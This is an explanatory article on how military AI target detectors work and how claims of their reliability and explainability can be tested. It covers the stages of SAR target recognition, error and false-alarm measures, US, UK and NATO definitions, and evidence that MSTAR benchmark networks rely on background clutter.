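# Military AI detectors: what evidence supports a claim that one is reliable and explainable

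## How a military detector works and how its errors are counted

A military AI detector is software that finds possible targets in sensor data and assigns each one a class, such as "tank" or "missile launcher". The data can come from a radar, camera, sonar or radio receiver. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades under the name automatic target recognition (ATR). The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines ATR in the narrow sense as the unaided processing of sensor data to locate and classify targets. A current example is Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017. It detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

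Developers and armed forces often call military AI detectors reliable and explainable, and they often offer a score as evidence, such as 95% detection or 99% accuracy. Whether the score supports the claim depends on which errors it counts and over what set of objects. That is hard to judge without knowing how the detector processes an image.

### One radar image, three stages

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path, and it works at night and through cloud. The classical design for finding targets in such images has three stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this design to work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes it in enough detail to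 follow an image through the stages.

The first stage, the prescreener, looks for bright spots. It compares the amplitude $X_t$ of each small cell of the image with 80 cells in a ring around it, leaving a gap so that a vehicle does not contaminate its own background. If $\hat\mu_c$ and $\hat\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ring, the prescreener reports the cell when

$$\frac{X_t-\hat\mu_c}{\hat\sigma_c} > K_{\text{CFAR}}$$

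where $K_{\text{CFAR}}$ is a fixed number. The subscript stands for "constant false alarm rate", because with bell-shaped (Gaussian) clutter a given $K$ produces the same rate of false alarms everywhere. Clutter means the unwanted returns in the scene, from ground, trees, buildings and so on. At high resolution it is usually not Gaussian, as Novak and colleagues noted, so the rate is not always constant in practice. The prescreener then groups neighbouring bright cells and cuts out a square 120 feet on a side around each group.

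The second stage, the discriminator, examines only those squares. It slides and rotates a vehicle-sized rectangle until the rectangle contains the most energy, then computes three features: how much the brightness varies, how the brightest points are arranged in space, and what share of the total power is in the brightest 5% of points. Vehicles concentrate their power in a few very bright points, while natural clutter spreads it more evenly. This stage rejects most natural clutter but passes most buildings and bridges.

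Finally, the classifier compares each remaining object with stored reference images of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer. There are 72 images of each vehicle, to cover every viewing direction. If the best match scores below 0.7, the classifier labels the object clutter. Otherwise, it labels the object as the best-matching vehicle.

Four years later, the laboratory published results for a successor meant to help image analysts. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) reports tests on 30 km² of clutter and 1,528 target images, compared with 5 km² and 339 targets in the 1993 test. For each stage, the table gives the false alarms per square kilometre and the probability of detection ($P_D$), the share of real targets that the system still reports after that stage.

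| After | 1993: false alarms per km² | 1993: $P_D$, no camouflage | 1993: $P_D$, camouflage | 1997: false alarms per km² | 1997: $P_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreening | 30 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 30 | 0.95 |
| Discrimination | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | about 1 | 0.90 |
| Classification | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | about 0.1 | 0.80 |

The prescreener needs a low threshold because the later stages cannot recover a target it misses. It therefore lets through many false alarms, which the later stages cut by a factor of 100 in the first system and about 300 in the second.

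The column of 1.00 detection rates is almost no evidence of reliability, because the engineers trained the system on the uncamouflaged vehicles and set its thresholds to catch all of them. The camouflaged vehicles are the real test. The false-alarm rate of 0.3 per km² is also less exact than it looks, because it comes to only one or two false alarms over 5 km².

Newer detectors learn their features from labelled images, and a single neural network may search and classify in one pass. Zhou and colleagues observe that "detection" often meant the prescreener alone in early papers and later came to include the discriminator. A "detection rate" of 95% may therefore describe only the first stage of a system whose end-to-end rate is 80%, as it would have in 1997.

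Detectors that use other sensors differ more in the early steps than in the late ones. A camera detector works from shape, colour and texture, and needs light and clear air. An infrared detector works from heat contrast, which can reverse. The same tank may be hotter than the field behind it at one hour and colder at another. Sonar software searches echoes or the sound a vessel makes, and water bends and scatters both. A radio-signal detector often has no picture to start from. It looks for energy that stands out from the noise at some frequency and time, and its classes are kinds of signal or transmitter. In each case, the software typically scores every candidate and applies a rule to decide which ones to report.

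### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

Call the score $s$ and the decision threshold $\tau$. The detector reports an object when $s > \tau$. Every object then falls into one of four boxes: a true positive (TP, a real target reported), a false negative (FN, a real target missed), a false positive (FP, a non-target reported) or a true negative (TN, a non-target left alone). The probability of detection, which machine-learning papers call recall, is

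$$P_D = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

The false alarm rate has the false reports on top, but engineers use several denominators:

$$\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\ \text{(per non-target)}, \qquad \frac{FP}{\text{area}}\ \text{(per km²)}, \qquad \frac{FP}{\text{time}}\ \text{(per hour)}$$

The unit used to count false alarms greatly affects how large the error rate seems. The 1997 prescreener raised 30 false alarms per km². If each pixel covers one square metre, that is 0.003% of pixels, which sounds negligible. Kerekes (2008) notes that detection decisions in studies of radar and hyperspectral (many-wavelength) images may be made per target or per pixel.

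Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The share of reports that are false is easy to confuse with the false alarm rate. At a false alarm rate of 1% per non-target, 1% of the harmless objects set off a report, but more than 90% of the reports can still be false, as the example further down shows.

None of these measures reveals which vehicle the software took for which. For that, testers use a confusion matrix, in which the entry $C_{ij}$ is the number of objects of true class $i$ that received label $j$. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, so

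$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i C_{ii}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}, \qquad \text{rate of taking } i \text{ for } j = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}$$

The 1997 tests show why the whole matrix is worth reading. The engineers included two vehicles that the classifier had not been trained on, a HMMWV (a light utility vehicle) and an M35 truck, for which the right answer was "unknown". With images at 0.3 m resolution, the classifier gave that answer for 187 of 244 HMMWV images. At 1 m, it did so for only 22 and labelled 145 as an M113 armoured personnel carrier, but it still answered "unknown" for 175 of 255 M35 images. The overall share of correct answers at 1 m, 45.4%, does not show this difference between the two vehicles.

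The end-to-end test used an improved classifier, but in separate trials that classifier still misidentified the HMMWV, a light vehicle, as an M113 armoured personnel carrier in 71 of 194 images. The figure of 0.1 false alarms per km² excludes these errors because it counts only objects in the clutter imagery. Readers concerned about light vehicles being mistaken for armour need to check the HMMWV row of the confusion matrix.

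### Trading detections against false alarms

Lowering $\tau$ catches more targets and lets in more clutter. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade. Each threshold gives one point $(P_{FA}(\tau), P_D(\tau))$, where

$$P_D(\tau)=\int_\tau^\infty p(s \mid \text{target})\,ds, \qquad P_{FA}(\tau)=\int_\tau^\infty p(s \mid \text{non-target})\,ds$$

Here $p(s \mid \text{target})$ is the distribution of scores among real targets, and $P_{FA}$ is the false alarm rate per non-target. Novak and colleagues put false alarms per km² on the horizontal axis instead of $P_{FA}$. If the scores of targets and non-targets did not overlap, some threshold would separate them perfectly. Kerekes points out that when they overlap, more true detections necessarily bring more false alarms.

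A detection rate reported without a false alarm rate is therefore close to meaningless, since anyone can reach 100% detection by setting $\tau$ low enough. A fair comparison holds one of the two fixed. In 1993 Novak and colleagues tested how much the radar's extra polarisation channels (different orientations of the radio wave) improved detection of camouflaged targets, with false alarm densities set equal. After prescreening, the system had detected 0.82 of the targets with all channels and 0.65 with one. After the last stage, the figures were 0.70 and 0.24. Comparing only the prescreeners would have badly understated the difference.

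### What rare targets do to precision

Consider an invented case. A detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 10 are missile launchers. It finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On average, over many such scenes, the counts are:

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other objects | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

Precision is 9.5 / 109.4, or 8.7%. About ten of every eleven reports are false. The general formula, with $\pi$ for the share of objects that are targets, is

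$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi P_D}{\pi P_D + (1-\pi)P_{FA}}$$

If $\pi = 0.5$, as in a test set with equal numbers of launchers and other objects, the same detector with the same threshold has a precision of 99%. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on a battlefield where launchers are rare.

Raising $P_D$ to 100% would hardly help, because precision in the first scene would still be only 9.1%. To make half the reports correct, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate roughly tenfold, to just under 0.1%. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because software that never reported anything would be 99.9% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the detector.

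Even with a precision of 8.7%, the detector may be very useful for cueing an analyst, because it narrows 10,000 objects down to about 109 and misses half a launcher on average, but using it to trigger a weapon would be indefensible.

The 1997 system found 80% of targets at 0.1 false alarms per km². Novak and colleagues expected Global Hawk, an uncrewed surveillance aircraft, to image 140,000 km² a day at 1 m resolution. At that false-alarm rate, the system would produce 14,000 false alarms a day, or nearly ten a minute. If the area held 100 launchers (again an invented number), the system would report 80 of them, and about one report in 176 would be right. The real figures could differ, because other terrain would not match the 30 km² in the test, and the full system had further filters, such as comparison with earlier images, that the test left out. Still, so many false alarms would help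 explain why the designers sent the reports to human analysts first.

### Developer tests and operational tests

Engineers produced all of the Lincoln Laboratory figures by running their own software on recorded images. This is developmental testing, whose main purpose is to improve the design. The Department of Defense guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) links this testing to the people who build the system and those who work out how troops will use it, so that they can avoid costly rework. A testing instruction from the Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense) explicitly allows the system developer, a contractor or the government to carry it out.

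An operational test examines the whole system, with representative users under realistic conditions. For the 1997 system, it would have measured the final target reports. Detection probabilities cannot verify the designers' claim that two analysts and a supervisor could produce these reports within five minutes, when seven analysts and a supervisor had needed about thirty.

In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees this work. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes its mission as ensuring adequate testing and providing independent evaluations. In a separate policy plan, DOT&E treats realistic conditions as central to testing but acknowledges that dedicated operational tests alone cannot adequately cover the complexity of software and AI models. Developmental results therefore remain part of the evidence, and readers need to know which kind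 of test produced each number.

The main American rulebook for operational tests of AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect since 9 December 2024. It requires testers to evaluate the model as part of the complete system, including any effect of compressing the model to fit other hardware, and to withhold an independent test set from the developer. Test strategies must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and others that suit the mission. The glossary defines those three but not false alarm rate, so testers of a detector should add that rate and state its unit.

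The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, because its drafters considered test procedures most mature there. It excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until procedures for them mature. It therefore covers a detector trained on labelled radar images but not a language model that ranks the detector's reports.

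That boundary already matters in practice. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an August 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, a 38-day strike campaign. The manual's procedures would cover a conventional detector in such a chain but not the language model.

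Official lists show no revision or replacement of the manual up to July 2026, though it may have changed since. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed it that month under its original date, with no change number. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* also lists the parent instruction, 5000.98, under its December 2024 date.

The rules around the manual have changed more than its text. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. Much of the manual appears to consist of such requirements. A programme office that cites the manual as proof of testing should be able to show which of its procedures the testers followed and which the board waived.

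## Turning "reliable" and "explainable" into claims that can be tested

An engineer, a Pentagon official and a salesman can each mean something different when they call the same detector reliable. Before anyone can test the claim, whoever makes it has to say which meaning they intend and what result would show it to be false. The same applies to "explainable", because it and related words have different meanings in American, British and NATO documents.

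### What "reliable" can mean

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function under stated conditions for a stated time. If failures come at a constant average rate, with a mean of $M$ hours between them, the probability of getting through $t$ hours without one is

$$R(t) = e^{-t/M}$$

A hypothetical detector with $M = 200$ hours has an 89% chance of completing a 24-hour watch without a failure. That figure depends on what counts as a failure. If the engineers count only crashes and broken parts, the detector could miss most of the tanks in view throughout the watch and still score 89%.

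In everyday speech, "reliable" mostly means accurate, but an accuracy figure may describe a much smaller job than the one the user has in mind. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives the example of a visual inspection model that is right on 95% of images. Some items are large enough to need 30 images each, so the chance of at least one error on such an item is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 78.5%. This calculation assumes that errors on different images are independent. They probably are not, since one odd surface can spoil several neighbouring images, and the real figure would then be lower, though still above 5%. A detector's user likewise cares about errors over an hour of watch or a strip of ground, and rarely about errors on one image.

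The Department of Defense uses "reliable" in yet another sense, as the name of one of the five ethical principles for AI it adopted in February 2020. According to the full text in GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*, AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and its safety, security and effectiveness must be "subject to testing and assurance within those defined uses" throughout its life. These requirements are useful, but they set no pass mark, so a reader who learns that a detector complies still does not know how many targets it finds.

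An earlier draft was slightly more demanding. The 2019 *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, from the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, asked for a well-defined "domain of use" and for tests of "robustness". The adopted text has "uses" and "effectiveness". A use can be as short as "find tanks in satellite images", while a domain suggests that someone should also state the terrain, weather and season. NATO's 2021 AI strategy refers to "use cases" but keeps "robustness".

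The Pentagon uses "reliability" more narrowly elsewhere. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to demonstrate "performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, and suitability under realistic conditions". Listing performance and effectiveness separately suggests that reliability doesn't already cover them.

Britain's definition of reliable AI comes closest to something a tester can use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) defines it as AI whose behaviour meets the intended outcomes "within acceptable performance criteria". It treats robustness (a proper response to inputs outside the intended design) and security separately. Project teams must set performance targets for a defined operating context and demonstrate them to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The directive also acknowledges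 that AI can't be expected to be reliable outside that context or guaranteed to be free of errors inside it. Its cover note calls the document in many ways an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet, so a British detector may not meet it today.

Three invented detectors show how these meanings come apart:

| Detector | Chance of 24 hours without a crash | Targets found at the agreed false alarm rate | Defined use, with tests for that use |
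|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 40% | Yes |
| B | 60% | 95% | Yes |
| C | 99% | 95%, on desert images | No; the army plans to use it in forests |

Detector A is reliable if an engineer counts only crashes, but it is useless for finding tanks. Whether it satisfies the Pentagon's principle depends on how broadly one interprets "assurance". Detector B is accurate when it works. Detector C has the best scores but is the only one that clearly fails the Pentagon's principle. It may also be the most dangerous, because the army could not learn about the problem with forests from those scores.

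### Explainable, interpretable, traceable, predictable

*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, argues that the Pentagon's principles are not enough on their own and that engineers, managers and operators need shared definitions. Confusion is worst around explainability, where people routinely treat four properties as one.

- **Interpretable:** a person can follow how the model gets from input to output. The 1993 Lincoln Laboratory discriminator comes close, because it used three features that an engineer could read off for any square of the image.
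- **Explainable:** the detector gives reasons for a particular output in terms its user understands, such as a highlighted patch of the image. A neural network with millions of parameters can do this even though nobody can follow its arithmetic. Whether the highlighted patch really drove the output, and whether seeing it helps anyone, are separate questions.
- **Traceable:** records connect an output to the software version, training data, requirements and tests behind it.
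- **Predictable to the user:** the user can say in advance when the detector is likely to be right or wrong. A crude detector that always misses tanks under trees is predictable without offering any explanation at all.

Of the Pentagon's five AI principles, "Traceable" comes closest to "explainable". Under it, the Department of Defense wants "relevant personnel" to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes and operational methods", with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The Defense Innovation Board had asked for this understanding only among "technical experts". The department's wording can naturally be read to include people such as operators and commanders, but it leaves "appropriate" undefined.

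NATO combines "Explainability and Traceability" in one of its six AI principles, all of which its revised strategy lists again by name. Under this principle, AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review methods, sources and procedures. A supplier could therefore claim to comply by keeping excellent records, even if it gave the operator no reasons for any output.

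The British principle, "Understanding", requires that AI systems and their outputs be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals". The UK Ministry of Defence says this understanding comes from transparency and explainability together. Its definition of "interpretability" is broader than the one above, since it includes explanations of outputs and measures of uncertainty. Its definition of "traceability" is narrower than in the American principle. It means that engineers can follow each requirement from the whole system down to the code that fulfils it, and back. The directive acknowledges that this is often impossible with machine learning, because no line of code corresponds to "recognise a howitzer". In those cases, the developer must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the requirement.

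JSP 936 also accepts that explaining an individual decision in human terms can be difficult or impossible. It says that the system's effectiveness is what matters, which makes testing critical. On this view, a well-tested detector may be acceptable even if its individual decisions cannot be explained. That seems right for many uses, but it does not help someone who has to judge one report or investigate one strike.

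The directive tells project teams to work out what level of understanding each group needs. *The UK's AI Principles*, a training tool for defence staff, names developers, operators and decision-makers among those groups. For a detector, a sensible allocation might look like this (the tests are suggestions, not official requirements):

| Person | Question to answer | Main need | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
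| Operator | Should I accept this report? | Predictability, and an explanation if it is quick and faithful | Show new scenes and ask the operator where the detector will go wrong |
| Tester | Where does it fail, and why? | Interpretability where possible; traceability to requirements | Match every requirement to a test result |
| Commander | When may my unit use it, and for what? | Predictability across the operating envelope | Describe a mission and ask whether the detector has shown adequate performance there |
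| Investigator | How did this report come about? | Traceability | Pick a logged report at random and reproduce it from the saved input and software version |

A supplier who says only that a detector is explainable has not said which row the claim belongs to. Official checklists can also be too vague to test. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a set of slides for the Pentagon's developmental test office, lists good requirements for AI systems. One is to "prioritize" the development of interpretable and explainable models, but no test could show that a team had failed to do so. Another is to log activity and audit the model's performance, which an investigator could check quickly.

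### A template for the claim

A testable claim about a detector needs at least these parts:

- **Target classes:** what it finds, which labels it assigns, and which look-alikes count as errors.
- **Sensor:** the type, resolution, range and viewing angle.
- **Software version:** the exact version, and whether it keeps learning in use.
- **Environment:** terrain, weather, season and clutter.
- **Enemy action:** the camouflage, decoys or jamming in the test, or a plain statement that there was none.
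- **Threshold:** the value of $\tau$, fixed before the test.
- **Error limits:** the lowest acceptable probability of detection and the highest acceptable false alarm rate, with its unit, plus a limit on wrong labels.
- **Confidence level:** how strongly the test results must support those limits.
- **Decision:** what someone will do with the output.

In symbols, the core of the claim is that, under the stated conditions and at threshold $\tau$,

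$$P_D(\tau) \ge p_0 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{false alarm rate}(\tau) \le f_0$$

with confidence $1-\alpha$, where $p_0$ and $f_0$ are the error limits. This confidence describes the test evidence. It is different from the confidence score that a detector attaches to each report, and the two are easy to mix up in a sales document. A detector can give every report a score of 99% on the strength of no test at all.

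*Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023), published by the US Army War College, provides a partial precedent. It recommends a model card, a standard summary of what a model does and where it works, and includes a sample for software that identifies tracked vehicles in satellite photographs. The sample lists a version number, six vehicle classes and a minimum image quality, below which it says performance drops off rapidly. It also requires a human operator to confirm or deny each identification. The developers did not train the model to distinguish friendly vehicles from enemy ones, which anyone told only that it "identifies targets" would need to know.

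The sample card also has gaps. Its performance entry lists classes and outputs but no error rates. The intended use covers "all biomes", but the evaluators broke the results down only by vehicle class, not by lighting or image resolution, so a good average could hide poor results at dusk. The test images come from the same collection as the training images. The "Reliability" section mostly describes how well the model's confidence scores match its performance, which is another meaning of the word.

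### Working the template on a published claim

*PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, published *人工智能擦亮“千里眼”* ("AI sharpens the far-seeing eye") on 18 November 2026. In it, Wu Zhijian (吴志建, 2026) writes that deep learning helps radar detect, track and identify targets through interference. According to Wu, convolutional networks (neural networks that learn local patterns) pick out subtle features of an echo, autoencoders (networks that learn to compress and rebuild a signal) filter out clutter and jamming, and the radar recognises interference and adjusts its own settings. These mechanisms are plausible, but Wu names no radar and reports no measured performance, so no trial could contradict the article.

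The article is a short newspaper piece for a general military audience, so it would be unfair to expect a test report. It is useful here because suppliers' claims often have the same form as the article's. The table compares what the article provides with an invented claim that a test could refute.

| Part of the claim | In the article | Invented claim |
|---|---|---|
| Target classes | Weak and small targets, stealthy targets, groups | Quadcopters and fixed-wing drones; a bird counts as a false alarm |
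| Sensor | Radar | One named ground radar, with targets 2–10 km away |
| Software version | None | Version 4.2, with learning switched off |
| Environment | Complex electromagnetic conditions | Flat farmland, with rain up to 4 mm an hour |
| Enemy action | Strong noise, false signals, jamming | One noise jammer 20 km away, of stated power and bandwidth |
| Threshold | None | Score above 0.6 |
| Error limits | None | Tracks at least 80% of drone passes; at most one false track an hour; right label for at least 90% of tracked drones |
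| Confidence level | None | 95% for each limit |
| Decision | None | Where an operator points a camera; no weapon release |

Suppose the testers fly 100 independent drone passes. If the true detection rate were exactly 80%, the radar would track 87 or more of them less than 5% of the time, so 87 tracks would support the claim at the stated confidence. It would also track 72 or fewer less than 5% of the time, so a result that low would refute the claim. Anything from 73 to 86 would neither support nor refute it at that confidence.

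The software version matters because, according to Wu, radar with deep learning can train during combat. If so, the software in use a week after the test may not be the version that passed, and an enemy who controls the jamming also controls part of the training data. Stadelmann and colleagues write that the vast majority of deployed machine-learning systems do not learn continually, so a supplier who claims that its system does should expect extra questions. The invented claim avoids the problem by switching learning off. A supplier who wanted to leave learning on would have to test the update process too. The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update, because new training can make a model lose what it learned earlier.

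The article also presents deep learning as a remedy for the weaknesses of conventional radar. To test that claim, someone would have to compare deep learning with conventional processing on the same echoes, under the same jamming and at the same false alarm rate. Otherwise, a result of 80% might only mean that the jammer was weak.

### Is validated performance enough for trust?

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College article, distinguishes trust, a person's attitude towards a system, from trustworthiness, the properties that would justify that attitude. An operator may trust a bad detector after a lucky week, or distrust a good one after a single miss.

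Pomales and Charnetzki quote a definition of trustworthiness from NIST, the US standards institute, and say the Pentagon now follows it. The definition concerns how far people can expect an information system to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, so a detector could meet it perfectly and still mistake every truck for a tank. The slides also cite NIST's broader list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, so this definition is not the whole official position. The trustworthiness metric they propose scores choices made during development, as a guide to planning tests. A high score would reflect the developer's practices but provide very little information about $P_D$.

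People disagree about whether good test results are enough to justify trust. Pfaff argues that they are not enough for AI that writes plans or predicts what an enemy will do, because there is often no right answer to score against. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on a false pattern. For such systems he would assess "fit", meaning whether people and machines together present relevant information clearly, reach plausible explanations, and revise them as conditions change.

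He largely concedes the point for detectors. He writes that validated reliability is "fine for classifier models" that identify enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle check an identification and have the model retrained if it was wrong. So the article does not support a supplier who wants to replace detection rates with claims about fit.

However, his reason for the exception is weaker in combat than it looks. If the detector misses a launcher, the operator has nothing to check. A contact on a jammed radar may be beyond the range of any camera. In those cases the operator has to rely mostly on the earlier tests, so it matters more that they covered similar conditions.

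Some of the argument for fit also applies to detectors. Pfaff cites Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. People could easily stop checking a detector that is right 99 times in 100. Fit also includes the burden on the user. The 14,000 false alarms a day estimated earlier for the 1997 system would overwhelm most teams, whatever its detection rate.

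Fit is weak as a standard because Pfaff gives no level at which a system fails. Commanders and staffs judge fit repeatedly during operations, which may be a good way to run a headquarters but cannot settle whether to buy a detector. Much of fit can still go into the template as a claim about the people and the software together. An invented example is: "At ten reports an hour, trained operators correctly accept or reject at least 90% of them, taking no more than 20 seconds each."

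The Department of Defense already says developmental testing should examine calibrated trust and human-machine teaming, among other things. Pfaff and colleagues explain that staff who trust the machine too much accept its output blindly, while if they trust it too little, the army loses the speed it bought the machine for. Only a trial with operators can show which of these happens, because the same software's results depend on whether the crew checks its reports or accepts them all.

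## Reading a benchmark score

Many of the numbers that suppliers and researchers report for a detector come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a shared set of labelled data, usually with an agreed split into training and test images, that lets teams compare methods on the same problem. Vehicle recognition in SAR images is a good example for learning to read benchmark scores, because researchers have used one benchmark, MSTAR, since the 1990s and have examined it closely.

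### What 99% on MSTAR covers

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) was a US research programme for which Sandia National Laboratories collected images from an aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later released some of them. Each public image is a small square, or "chip", with one vehicle at its centre. The usual test has ten classes: two tanks, four other armoured vehicles, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer.

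Under the "standard operating condition", researchers train on 3,671 chips taken with the radar looking 17° below the horizontal (the depression angle) and test on 3,203 taken at 15°. Deep networks now score about 99% on this test, according to a single-author preprint, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026).

The test is easy in several ways. A change of 2° makes a vehicle's shadow about 14% longer and changes little else. The vehicle is always in the middle of the image, on open grass. There are also very few vehicles. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) note in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* that only two of the ten classes come in three variants. The 3,203 test chips therefore seem to show about 14 vehicles, imaged by radar from nearly every direction, and the training chips show the same ones. A network with 99.1% accuracy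 makes about 29 errors on the test, so a difference of a few images can change which method ranks first.

Every chip contains a vehicle, so the score measures only classification, not how many vehicles a detector would find in a wide scene or how many false alarms it would raise there.

The "extended operating conditions" are harder. In *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), they involve training at 17° and testing a few vehicle types at 30° or 45°, testing on different versions of the BMP-2 and T-72, or adding noise to the images. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a count of more than 50 different set-ups for the standard and extended conditions together, so a supplier who reports good results "under extended conditions" has to say which ones. They also point out that some of the added difficulties are artificial. For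 example, researchers often imitate an obstacle in front of a vehicle by filling part of the image with zeros.

Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), engineers on the MSTAR programme, wrote in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that recognisers which match targets against measured examples are limited to the situations in their reference data. They favoured models that could predict how a target would look in a new situation. Today's networks also learn mostly from measured examples, so the warning applies to them too.

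### Naming a vehicle from the grass around it

A network can score well on MSTAR partly by recognising the ground. It happens like this:

1. The radar images each class of vehicle on its own patch of ground. All the patches are grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the plants affect the echo.
2. The chips of one class therefore tend to share a certain brightness and texture outside the vehicle.
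3. Training rewards any pattern that reduces errors, so the network learns the grass along with the vehicle.
4. The test chips show the same vehicles on similar ground, so the habit costs nothing and the score stays high.
5. When a vehicle moves to other ground, the learned pattern is useless or points to the wrong class.

The explanation in the first step is plausible but incomplete, because the details of the collection that might settle it are not public, as Shaya notes. The correlation itself is well documented. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, compared the brightness of the vehicle with that of the clutter, using the signal-to-clutter ratio

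$$\text{SCR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\text{mean pixel value of the target}}{\text{mean pixel value of the clutter}}$$

The ratio differed from class to class, and the pattern across classes was nearly the same in the training and test sets.

Li and colleagues then measured how much eight networks used each part of the image. They divided every chip into target ($T$), shadow ($S$) and clutter ($C$), and replaced one or more of these regions with faint noise. For each combination they recorded $v$, the network's score for the correct class. The contribution of clutter is its Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among players. It averages the gain from adding clutter over every order in which the regions could be restored:

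$$\phi_C = \tfrac13\big[v(C)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac16\big[v(TC)-v(T)\big]+\tfrac16\big[v(SC)-v(S)\big]+\tfrac13\big[v(TSC)-v(TS)\big]$$

Dividing by the sum of the absolute values for all three regions gives a share. The table lists the networks by their clutter share.

| Network | Clutter | Target | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.0% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 92.8% |
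| EfficientNet-B1 | 33.3% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 34.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 95.8% |
| A-ConvNet | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ResNet34 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 26.1% | 95.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

The network with the highest accuracy also relied most on clutter. In four of the eight networks, clutter contributed more than the vehicle did. In A-ConvNet, the vehicle's presence on balance lowered the score for the right answer in the four classes with the lowest signal-to-clutter ratios.

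The exact shares deserve some caution because they depend on what replaces a missing region, and on outlines that come from 3D models and do not always fit the radar image. They also describe the network's scores during training, so a clutter share of 50% does not mean that half the correct answers would disappear without the grass. The shadow is a legitimate clue because its shape depends on the vehicle.

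To test whether brightness explained this, Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter so that each chip had a random signal-to-clutter ratio between 11 and 14 decibels, regardless of its class. The clutter shares fell, so brightness was part of the cause. Networks with many parameters still used the clutter, apparently through its texture, which the rescaling had not changed.

Shaya blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every chip and trained a network on the remaining frame of grass, which was 16 pixels wide. The network identified 73.3% of the test vehicles correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When trained on only the central 64 × 64 pixels, it reached 98.5%, so the middle of the chip also contains enough information for a high score. The ordinary benchmark score cannot show whether a given network depends on the middle of the chip or the grass around it.

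An older experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, gives more direct evidence on this. When they removed the clutter from the images, a trained network's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as when they masked the vehicle (27%). Some of that drop may have occurred because the masked images looked unlike those the network was trained on.

Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2004, and there are partial remedies. *Feature Disentanglement Based on Dual-Mask-Guided Slot Attention for SAR ATR Across Backgrounds* (2025) describes a network that separates the vehicle from the background before classifying it. The network scored 93.9% on the standard test, and the background contributed under 1% to its decisions, as measured by a two-region version of the Shapley measure. ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 98.2%, but clutter contributed 50% to its decisions, so a buyer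 who chose it from the leaderboard alone could well be making the wrong choice for vehicles on unfamiliar ground. The newer network has not yet been shown to work there, because the new backgrounds in its tests were random noise and its method for finding the vehicle relies partly on the vehicle being in the centre of the chip, as it always is in MSTAR.

### A harder benchmark

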